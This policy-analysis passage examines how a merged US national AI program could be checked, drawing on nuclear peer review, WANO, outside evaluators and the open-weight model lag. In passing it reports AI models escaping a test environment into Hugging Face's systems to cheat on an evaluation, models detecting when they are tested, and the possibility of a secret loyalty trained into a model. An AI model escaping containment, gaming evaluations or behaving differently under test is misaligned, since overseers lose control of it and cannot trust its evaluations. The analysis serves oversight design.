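The board would be the strongest of the four. Congress would give it the power to decide whether a large model could be trained at a new scale and whether a finished model could be used for particular kinds of research. A supermajority would have to agree at the most important checkpoints: before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before the model gained access to further systems or data.

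Hastings-Woodhouse models her proposed board's appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees safety at the Energy Department's weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, and the Senate must confirm them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The Energy Department must give the agency access and answer its recommendations but can reject them, whereas a refusal from Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be binding.

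Members would need both to understand the models and to have the power to stop them. Many qualified people would already be working for the program, so she suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a warning about giving experts no vote. In 1945 its Interim Committee took advice from a panel of four physicists, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan and set out their objections in a report and a petition.

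An auditor could examine much of the program but would have little power to stop anything. Federal inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. If the program were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could examine it and would have to report regularly to Congress. The public could later read those reports, except for anything that threatened national security, which might be most of what mattered. Existing inspectors also lack expertise in AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like those Congress set up for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. She would model the technical work on a team at Anthropic whose job is to show how the company's own safety methods could fail.

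The risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not manage the risk. The aim is to stop people from adjusting an estimate to suit a decision they have already made. In 1983 the National Research Council recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessing and managing risk in federal agencies, but it did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might then communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate staff. Even so, program leaders would probably choose and pay this team. There is also no well-established method for estimating such probabilities, so a director who disliked an estimate of 5 per cent could find a qualified person who thought it was 0.5 per cent.

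Her dissent channel follows a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants. A panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews a technical objection and tries to resolve it. The complainant can stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and can appeal. But employees elsewhere in government have suffered retaliation for using such channels, even where the rules forbade it. Legal protection is also uncertain, because it covers contractors when they report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which may be hard to prove about a model that has not yet done anything wrong.

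These bodies would have some advantages over a rival company. They could examine unfinished models and internal records, and the board could stop a training run, which Google cannot do to OpenAI. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even a junior engineer call an immediate halt, but the longer it lasted, the more senior the approval it would need.

All four would still depend on the same government that wanted the program to succeed. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances, and they have not seen a convincing answer. A board created by statute could at least appeal to Congress and the courts, but a monitoring team could appeal only to the board.

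Every internal safeguard would also be weaker in a merged program than in a company with competitors, because staff would have fewer places to go. Researchers who lose confidence in one lab can now move to another, or threaten to. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, had previously worked at OpenAI. After a full merger, someone who quit in protest would have no other American frontier lab to join.

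### Two weapons laboratories with one owner

The American nuclear weapons program shows that a government can own an entire program and still have its experts check one another. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, is responsible for the stockpile and relies on three laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. During the Cold War, teams from Los Alamos and Livermore competed formally to design nuclear warheads, each supported by a separate branch of Sandia. Nuclear tests then showed whether a design worked, as the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains.

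After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, scientists could no longer settle disagreements about a weapon by detonating it, so they had to rely much more on expert review within and between the weapons laboratories. Congress made part of this review mandatory. Each year, under *50 U.S.C. § 2525*, the head of each laboratory must assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons for which that laboratory is directly responsible. The commander of US Strategic Command separately assesses the weapons' military effectiveness.

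To help with this work, each laboratory head must set up at least one "red team" of experts to look for faults, including people from both of the other laboratories. The U.S. Code also lets the NNSA create "dual validation teams", whose members come from the laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for the warhead. These teams have access to all relevant data from underground tests and routine stockpile inspections, and they must do their own calculations and experiments.

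A national AI program could copy this fairly directly. Congress could require the program to keep two laboratories with separate directors, staff and models, and require each to examine the other's work. Reviewers would have a legal right to the data, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have in 2025, and would stay close enough to the work to understand it. The laboratories could still act as peers under one owner, and they would not need the Forum to bring them together because the law would require them to review each other.

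The National Academies committee judged peer review at the laboratories to be robust but found that design competition was not. *Committee* (Tabirian, 2016) reports the committee's view that the remaining competition was inadequate to maintain the skills needed to design and produce weapons. Competition had previously trained the reviewers. If review outlasted competition in AI too, a second laboratory that only examined the first one's models would gradually lose the expertise that had made it useful. To keep that expertise, it would have to go on building frontier models of its own.

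Keeping two full laboratories in the national program would divide the country's computing power, which many people want a merger to pool. A director under pressure to beat China would be tempted to merge them. Forethought describes a compromise with less duplication, in which a central project does only the basic training and safety testing, and several private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Those companies would learn a lot about how the models behave and would have customers to protect, although they could not reproduce the training.

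AI also differs from warheads in ways that make review harder. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, so an annual assessment makes sense, but a lab may replace its best model within months. Tests of AI are less conclusive, too. Exploding a nuclear bomb showed fairly clearly whether it worked. An AI model can pass thousands of tests and still behave differently in use, and there is evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested. Two laboratories that learned their methods from the same people might both miss such behavior.

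Nuclear weapons reviewers also work in secret. They may persuade the government that a warhead is safe, but most citizens have to take the government's word for it. People may accept that for a weapon that stays in storage, but be less willing to accept it for AI models that affect their jobs, run public services or, as happened in 2026, break into other organisations' computers.

### Critics who build no models

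Musk thinks it is "quite difficult" for a government official without deep technical understanding to judge whether a model is ready for release. He is probably right about most officials, but the alternatives include outside evaluators as well as competitors. Outside evaluators test or inspect a developer's models without building rival ones. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models. This suggests that both companies think an organisation can evaluate models competently without training a frontier model.

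The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, is a harder test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an internal evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, neither of which competes with OpenAI, both published reports on the incident in August. But outside investigators need the developer's records, including the model's reasoning, to learn why a model acted as it did, so they depend heavily on the developer's cooperation.

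A developer can also refuse outside testing. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI institute, AISI, for testing before release. According to the law firm, this was a first for a major model, after two years in which most leading labs had cooperated voluntarily. The refusal drew criticism and increased the pressure to give AISI legal powers. People could react because they knew that the model existed and that AISI had not tested it, but a secret program could refuse without anyone outside finding out.

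In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding outside evaluators in the labs, and OpenAI indicated that it would support giving them access similar to an employee's, according to Rai. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can support audits it controls while opposing audits required by law. A national program could do the same more successfully because it would be part of the government that writes the rules.

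Evaluators inside a national program would need a legal right to enter, to see unreleased models and their records, and to report to someone other than the director. They would also need security clearances. Officials would decide who received one, and could revoke a troublesome evaluator's clearance without formally overruling their findings. Congress could reduce this danger by letting evaluators challenge the loss of a clearance before an independent panel. It could also require the program to publish a short verdict on each major model, even when the evidence stays secret. A verdict such as "the evaluators did not approve this model" would reveal little to a foreign government.

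A merger would also weaken evaluators by leaving them fewer models to compare. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic ran the same tests on six models from two companies. It found the absolute scores almost meaningless, and much of what it learned came from the differences between models. With a single domestic program, an evaluator could still compare new models with old ones, or with the best foreign and freely available models, but it would have no equally capable American model from another developer. If only the program's staff worked with the strongest models, evaluators might also lose touch with the latest techniques, just as the weapons laboratories risked losing their design skills.

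Critics do not have to be competing labs, since a skilled evaluator with full access can learn more about an unreleased model than a competitor with an ordinary account. But a competitor does not need anyone's permission to stay independent, because it has its own models, money and staff, and does not rely on the government to keep renewing them.

### Who pays the critics

The AI Safety Fund has always received part of its money from the companies whose products its grants help to examine. Other donors included Schmidt Sciences, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. An outside institute used to handle the grants, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of its members' employees, now awards them itself.

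This arrangement already gives researchers a reason to be tactful, but competition between the companies that donate partly protects them. If a grant recipient finds a serious fault in a Google model, Google may be unhappy while Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are not. After a merger, the four companies would share a budget and a reputation, so every finding about an American frontier model would concern the same donor. The philanthropies would matter much more, because they would be the only donors with no stake in the result.

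The fund will need new money in any case. After two rounds of grants, less than $2.8 million of its $12 million is left, before running costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. A national program could easily replenish the fund, since $12 million would be a trivial part of its budget. Researchers who relied on the next grant might then avoid the questions most likely to annoy the program's leaders, even if no one told them to.

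An organisation can sometimes criticise the body that pays it. The NNSA sponsored the National Academies study of its own laboratories, and the committee still concluded that design competition was not in good shape. This is real evidence, but limited, because the committee's remedy was more design work for the laboratories, which a sponsor can accept more easily than advice to stop. A better test would be whether reviewers paid by a national AI program would tell it to abandon its newest model a month before a Chinese rival was due to appear.

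Some arrangements would make that kind of report more likely. Congress could pay the evaluators directly, so that the program's director had no say in their budget. It could commit the money for several years, as the Forum's members do with their fees, so that nobody could cut off funding after one unfavorable report. Philanthropies could pay for work the government did not want, and foreign developers might contribute too. Funding a body the size of the Forum in these ways would not cost much.

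Funding from elsewhere would not give outsiders access to the program's secret models. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the Virology Capabilities Test, which one of the fund's grants supported. A philanthropy could pay for a harder version without asking the program, and outsiders could run it on any model they could access. But they would need the program's permission to run it on a model the program kept secret.

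## Members from other countries

If the American labs merged, developers in other countries would remain independent, and the Frontier Model Forum might recruit them to replace the members it lost. The nuclear power industry has had an international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, since 1989. Many of its members are state-owned companies with no domestic rival, and Russian and Ukrainian operators have both stayed in it through the war between their countries. The comparison may not hold, however, because these members run power stations, and a national AI program might have more in common with a weapons laboratory.

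### What nuclear operators built after Chernobyl

Before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, the nuclear industry was divided along Cold War lines. In October 1987, power company executives met in Paris and set up a committee to plan a worldwide association for exchanging operating experience. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, 144 companies signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. The signing took place in Moscow (WANO, 2019). The charter required each company to supply information as well as receive it.

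The companies joined largely out of self-interest. A serious accident at one reactor could turn voters and governments against nuclear power everywhere, so every operator had a stake in how well the others ran their reactors. William Cavanaugh, then WANO's chairman, told members in 2007 that the risk to each company's business depended on other members' safety as well as its own.

Neither state ownership nor political hostility has kept operators out of WANO. *Multinational networks among operators*, a page by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes WANO as having "no direct association with governments", but many governments own member operators. According to WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021*, the association had 127 members. They included Iran's nuclear power company, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear power stations and belongs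 to the state corporation Rosatom. WANO's regional centre in Tokyo serves operators from both India and Pakistan, and from both mainland China and Taiwan.

A country's only operator can therefore still have peers abroad, since people who know how to run a reactor work in more than 30 countries. This is WANO's main lesson for a Forum that had lost its American members, and it is somewhat encouraging.

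### How operators review one another

WANO's most demanding activity is the peer review, in which operators from other companies inspect a plant. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, took part in a 2013 review and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014.

The plant invites the team and agrees a date. The team leader must have reached plant manager level and have at least ten years' experience in the industry. Up to 25 other professionals come from member companies, including someone from each regional centre if possible. About six months before the visit, the plant sends the team its procedures, performance figures, self-assessments and analyses of past mishaps.

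The reviewers then spend at least ten long working days on site. They watch people work, observe control-room crews on a simulator, interview staff, check documents and compare notes at a daily meeting. They judge the plant against written objectives, which Kovynev likens to a description of an ideal nuclear station. Where the plant falls short, they record an "area for improvement", with the facts behind it and the probable causes. They check that the plant's managers agree with the facts, and present the main problems directly to the company's chief executive. A smaller team usually returns about two years later to see what has changed.

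Only the company and WANO's regional centres receive the review report. Peter Prozesky, WANO's chief executive when *Building on the past* appeared, argued that the reports could be hard-hitting because they were secret, and that staff would stop speaking openly if WANO published them. He saw minimum standards as the job of national regulators. These points are reasonable, but without the reports, outsiders have to rely on WANO and its members to tell them how well the reviews work.

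WANO is not a regulator and cannot close a plant, so a bad review can improve a plant only through embarrassment and help. The chief executive receives a number that ranks the plant against the rest of the industry. WANO can send experts to help with the problems, and its *Overview of services* describes a newer system in which a plant's performance alone determines how closely the association works with it. This kind of peer pressure depends on having many members to compare. A ranking among more than 400 reactors is informative, but a national AI program ranked against four much weaker foreign companies would learn only that it was ahead.

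The reviews can also miss problems with a plant's design, as they did at Fukushima Daiichi. In February 2010 WANO told its members that every commercial nuclear plant in the world had had a peer review. Thirteen months later a tsunami overwhelmed Fukushima Daiichi. WANO's reviews had covered how people ran plants, but not the events the plants were designed to withstand. Reviewers now take some account of design, though they still do not recommend changes to it. Prozesky claimed only that WANO would have "a better chance" of noticing such a problem today.

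Long gaps between reviews have been another weakness. WANO began requiring members to undergo peer reviews in the mid-2000s, at first every six years. After Fukushima it shortened the interval to four years, with a follow-up halfway through, according to WANO's *Peer review*. Before reviewers in the United States began continuous monitoring in 2014, an average of nearly a dozen plants declined within a few years of an evaluation, according to WANO. Members elsewhere also came to feel that four years was a long wait, outgoing chairman Tom Mitchell told Dalton (2025) in *Global Nuclear Safety Group WANO Rolls Out New Service*.

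WANO still does a full review every four years. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* reports that WANO now also collects about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter. Most are early signs of trouble, such as a growing maintenance backlog. WANO chose them by searching more than 1,000 old review reports, with help from machine learning, for what had tended to come before serious problems.

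An international AI body would need data from its members more than visits to them, because frontier models change so quickly. A national program could report how many test failures its staff had yet to investigate, how many people could copy its most capable model, or how often managers had overruled a safety team. These numbers would reveal little about how the program builds its models. But nobody has reviewed enough AI labs to know which numbers matter, so the first indicators would be guesses.

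### Russia's place in nuclear bodies since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant, WANO had members in both countries. Ukraine's nuclear plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre since 1989. On 31 March 2022, WANO's board agreed to move the Ukrainian operator Energoatom and its four plants to the Paris centre, at Energoatom's request (*World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). The closed Chernobyl plant received approval for the same move in July (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022). According to the Ukrainian outlet Espreso, the final reason for the Chernobyl request was that the Moscow centre had not issued a single statement condemning Russia's actions.

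Russian operators stayed in WANO after the war in Ukraine began. WANO's president at the time, Nikolay Sorokin, was also Russian. Neftegaz.RU's *The Chief Inspector of Rosenergoatom Nikolay Sorokin becomes the new President* had reported his election before the war. He co-signed a foreword that offered WANO's full support to all commercial nuclear plants and acknowledged "the conflict currently taking place in Ukraine". In October 2022 the board promised to maintain WANO's unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. Two years later WANO (2024) made the same promise to Zaporizhzhia and to the Kursk plant in Russia, and pledged that no member's power station would become isolated from the industry. The resolution called military activity near nuclear plants an unacceptable risk and appealed to "all parties"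 without assigning blame.

Russian plants still receive WANO peer reviews. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* describes a two-week visit by a 13-person team to the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating power station in the Russian Arctic. According to Rosatom, which owns the plant, the team found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. This claim is hard to assess because the reviewers came from WANO's own Moscow centre and only Rosatom has publicly described their findings. The Moscow centre also remains part of the wider association. Its chairman, who runs Armenia's nuclear plant, attended WANO board meetings in Budapest in October 2025, according to Armenian NPP's *Participation in the Meetings of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO)* (2025).

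Bodies made up of governments and regulators responded in different ways, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA demands Russian exit from Zaporizhzhia* (2022) and RUSI's *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence*.

| Body | Members | Response to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| WANO | Nuclear operators | Kept the Russian operators and moved Ukraine's to another centre |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Governments | Its board voted 26 to 2 for Russia to leave Zaporizhzhia, but a Russian kept a senior post |
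| Nuclear Energy Agency | Governments, within the OECD | Suspended Russia in April 2022 |
| Multilateral Design Evaluation Programme | National nuclear regulators | Kept a Russian official as chairman |

In their commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, Darya Dolzikova and Jack Watling explain what a state can gain by staying. The design programme reviews new types of reactor, and nearly all its members besides Russia were buyers or likely buyers of Russian reactors. According to correspondence they had seen, the reviews increased trust in Russian designs, and a working group on high-temperature reactors was a way for Russia to gain access to Chinese and South African technology. Dolzikova and Watling still think Russia should remain in nuclear safety forums, because the effects of an accident would cross borders, but they want its leadership roles reviewed.

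WANO held together and could keep talking to the people running reactors on both sides of the war in Ukraine because it passed no judgement on it. Many Ukrainians found that silence hard to forgive. An AI association that wanted to keep American and Chinese members through a crisis over Taiwan would probably have to withhold judgement too. It would also have to watch for members who joined mainly to collect other members' methods.

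### A power company or a weapons laboratory

WANO defines an operator as an organisation with at least one reactor that generates power "for peaceful purposes". Russia, China, India and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons, but their power station operators can join while their weapons laboratories stay outside, and reviewers who visit a power station learn very little about warheads.

A national AI program would be much harder to divide, because one model can do both defensive and offensive work. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected companies so they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using the same model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. Both tasks require the same skill at finding flaws. A foreign reviewer who learned how well Mythos repaired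 American software would also have a fair idea of how well it could break into Chinese systems.

Whether the program resembled a commercial supplier or a weapons laboratory would depend partly on why the government had created it. A program meant to supply businesses and prevent accidents would have customers, some of them abroad, and good reason to reassure them. A program meant to beat China would treat its newest model's abilities as a military secret. American calls for a state-led AGI effort have stressed building AGI first, so the weapons laboratory is the better comparison. American weapons laboratories do have their work reviewed, but the law assigns that job to other American laboratories.

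National AI programs would also have different incentives from nuclear plant operators. Electricity companies in different countries seldom compete for the same customers, and no army gains when a foreign reactor runs badly. In AI, one country's failure may give its rival a lead. If one program told another how to stop a model from deceiving its operators, the recipient's model would become safer but also more dependable for military use.

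Even so, AI rivals share some dangers. An engineered pandemic would cross borders more easily than fallout, and a model that escaped its developer's control could enter computers anywhere, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. A program concerned only with its own country would still have reason to want foreign labs to contain their models.

Countries could act on that shared interest by borrowing WANO's old division between operation and design. Foreign reviewers could examine how a program guards its models against theft, who can stop a training run, how staff report near misses, and whether test environments really cut models off from the internet. They would not need to see the training methods or the models. Such reviews could catch careless containment, which has already caused harm. They would miss a fault built into a model during training, such as a secret loyalty, just as WANO's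 reviews of operations missed the weakness at Fukushima.

### Possible members abroad

The clearest list of potential recruits is the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

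The companies promised to have ways to shut models down and to allow testing by outsiders. Macron said participants had also made commitments on sharing alerts after serious incidents, which is close to the Forum's work. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration is weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so each signatory can still decide for itself how dangerous a model has to be before the company must stop. The objection is sound, but the Forum is voluntary too, and a weak declaration can still show which companies are willing to talk to each other.

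After an American merger, the most plausible members from that list would be Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which build general-purpose language models. Black Forest Labs is known for generating images and Synthesia for video, so their engineers might have little to say about a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Mistral and Cohere would probably still lag well behind a program that combined the staff and computers of six American companies. They could pass on threats they had seen and compare safeguards, but they might not recognise a danger that appeared only in much stronger models.

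Several countries working together might create a stronger peer. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that "mid-sized economies" develop advanced AI jointly. It warns that countries without cutting-edge models or the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependence and weakness. An American merger would make that warning more persuasive. It might also help the joint effort recruit, because foreign researchers who could not get American security clearances would need somewhere else to work. The effort is still only a plan, but if it succeeded, the American program would have an allied peer with its own frontier models, just as WANO's members have peers in one another.

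The United States could instead bring its allies into the project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

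These arrangements would give allied governments far more power than a WANO reviewer has. But members would also agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval, so the allies would lose the chance to build an independent model to compare with the project's. The proposal is a work in progress, and its author tentatively favours the idea but has grown more hesitant about it. An international project would affect the Forum much as a national one would, but across nine countries.

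The strongest foreign developers are probably in China. The Cairo Review describes China's AI industry as a mixture of private and partly private firms that compete hard, while the state steers them through model registration, procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing power. If the United States merged its labs and China did not, most of the world's separate frontier developers might be Chinese. They could benefit from an international body because their engineers depend on open research networks. But given the state's influence over the industry, a Chinese lab probably could not join without its government's consent.

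### Why they might not get in

Export controls could restrict membership even before any secrecy rules applied. American rules can treat explaining a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The rules generally exempt published material, so the Forum could still send its issue briefs anywhere. Sharing unpublished details of how a safeguard works might require a licence, and a licence that took two months would come too late for a warning about an attack under way.

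Classification would restrict sharing further. Allied governments do share secrets, and a British official with the right clearance might see test results that the program kept from American companies. Mistral's engineers would have a harder time getting those results. The program could give them warnings with the sensitive details removed, but foreign members with their own frontier models would expect information in return for sharing what they knew about those models, and WANO's charter required that kind of exchange.

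Even close allies worry about theft. Forethought's proposal would encrypt the trained models and divide them into parts, one for each founding country, so that no partner held a complete copy. The fear is stronger with China. The Forum's best-documented exchange, in April 2026, helped American companies catch Chinese labs copying their models. Inviting DeepSeek into the Forum would therefore be awkward, because its staff would be asked to confide in the people who had been watching for their queries. Chinese engineers could also learn how American companies detect copying.

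The distrust is mutual. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats frontier AI mainly as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see each safety standard as a possible way to exclude it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested using America's lead to build an international system that might include China, with the IAEA as a model. A private company can suggest this without committing its government, but the same suggestion from the director of a national program would sound like an offer from the White House.

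A European lab might hesitate to rely on warnings from a US national program if an official in Washington could stop those warnings without notice. In 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a US government directive that it considered unwarranted. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute fed European distrust of American dominance in AI.

The national program and developers in other countries could still exchange some information, mainly about people whom no government wants to help. If a terrorist group asks an American model how to culture a pathogen and the program closes its account, the group may turn next to a French or Chinese model. The program would lose little by sending the other developers the account details and the pattern of questions, and each side would want such warnings from the other. An international body could begin by sharing them.

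### Governments as the members

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their own government did not. As divisions of a national program, they could not make international promises independently of the government. A decision to join a safety association would go through the officials who handle trade, alliances and military secrets, so a tariff dispute could delay a warning about a jailbreak.

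The experience of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) suggests that a national AI program could keep its foreign contacts. Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear power stations, is part of the state company Rosatom, yet it has kept its contacts during the war in Ukraine. Other members were willing to treat it as a fellow operator rather than an arm of the Kremlin because they had known its engineers for decades and feared another Chernobyl more than what Russia might learn from them. A new AI program would start without those relationships, and foreign governments would have good reason to fear what it might learn.

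Government institutes might be more natural partners for the national program. Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models, and an international network has linked such institutes since 2024. Their staff can hold clearances, and allied governments already have agreements to protect one another's secrets. A British institute could test an American model before release and report to its own ministers, whose jobs would not depend on the program's director.

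However, an institute that trains no frontier models is an outside evaluator, not a peer. It would need an invitation, which Britain has little power to demand. The American institute would be in an even weaker position, because it would be judging its own government's work. Its standing is already uncertain. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary evaluations, but soon took it down.

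Even mutual testing is a distant prospect between the United States and China, and the two governments have begun with smaller steps. The Cairo Review says that they discussed a dialogue on frontier AI at their May 2026 summit, mainly because of Mythos. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a broader dialogue, Axios reported. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials could use such a channel to explain that it was an accident before Chinese officials mistook it for an attack.

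A merger could help officials answer an urgent question from Beijing about an intrusion more quickly. Officials may now have to find out which company's model is responsible and persuade the company to explain what happened. In a national program, they could order the model's operators to answer. But China would have more reason to doubt the answer, because it would come from the government that owned the model and might have ordered the intrusion. While the labs are separate, a company's own records, or an investigation by an independent group like METR, could support the official account.

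## Open-weight and smaller developers left outside the program

A national program would leave out some developers, both at home and abroad. Some publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others build specialist models for a single field, or adapt somebody else's model and sell the result. The Frontier Model Forum could recruit these developers, but warning them would matter even more, because the best open-weight models now match the best closed ones within about two to seven months. How many of these developers remained would depend on whether the program took only the leading labs or also the computers that everyone else needs.

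### Who would be left

If the program took in only the labs, American companies such as Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, and the start-up Thinking Machines, which makes Inkling, could keep releasing open-weight models. But they are exceptions. Nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models come from China, according to a survey by the research firm RedMonk that @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarised in September 2026.

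Amazon, a member of the Forum, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka (2026) ranks it first among American open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* OpenAI, Google and Meta have also released open-weight models (Tech.eu, *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance*, 2026). A merger of all six members would therefore absorb much of America's open-weight development along with its closed labs. Copies of Ergo that people had already downloaded would still work, but there might never be a successor.

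Control of computing power would have a wider effect. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the possibility that the program could use the Defense Production Act to stop frontier training elsewhere. If it did, start-ups would suffer first, since most rent computers and could not outbid a government with priority. Some might instead sell services built on the program's model.

But open-weight developers need less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese lab Moonshot used 5.8 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Epoch's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, is eleven times as high. Yet the two models score within two points of each other on Epoch's capability index. President Biden's 2023 order required reports only from developers who used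 more than 100 trillion trillion operations, and Kimi K2.5 needed about 6 per cent of that. To stop an American company from training a similar model, officials would have to ration computing power so tightly that the limits would also affect universities and drug companies.

American rationing would not reach data centres in China, so its main effect could be to end American open-weight training without affecting Chinese developers. It would also do little about models already in circulation. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, an August 2025 finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, covers models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card.

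Specialist developers are easier to overlook. The networking company Cisco, for example, has released Antares, a set of open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company like this may know more than the program about one narrow danger, even if its models never come near the frontier in general capability.

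### How far behind open-weight models are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the strongest open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Their test was lenient, counting an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of their statistical resamplings of the scores. When they required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

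Raschka used another index and measured the lag from the first day a public closed model had reached an open-weight model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag grows daily until a stronger open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British institute AISI, tested models' cyberattack skills on 70 short tasks and in simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks, but in that network it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has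 few such networks. The American institute, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter test |
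| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |

The general figures are probably too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run a model badly and make it look weaker than it is. Closed labs also hold back some of their best models, so public comparisons can't include them.

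### The deadline for a warning

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders can act before anyone can download the same abilities without the safeguards. If the program discovered a new danger, its warning would have to leave the classified system within that time, with enough days to spare for people to do something about it. A warning is fully useful only if

*d* + *p* < *g*

where *d* is the number of days officials take to declassify and deliver it, *p* is the number of days recipients need to prepare, and *g* is the number of days before an open-weight model acquires the same ability.

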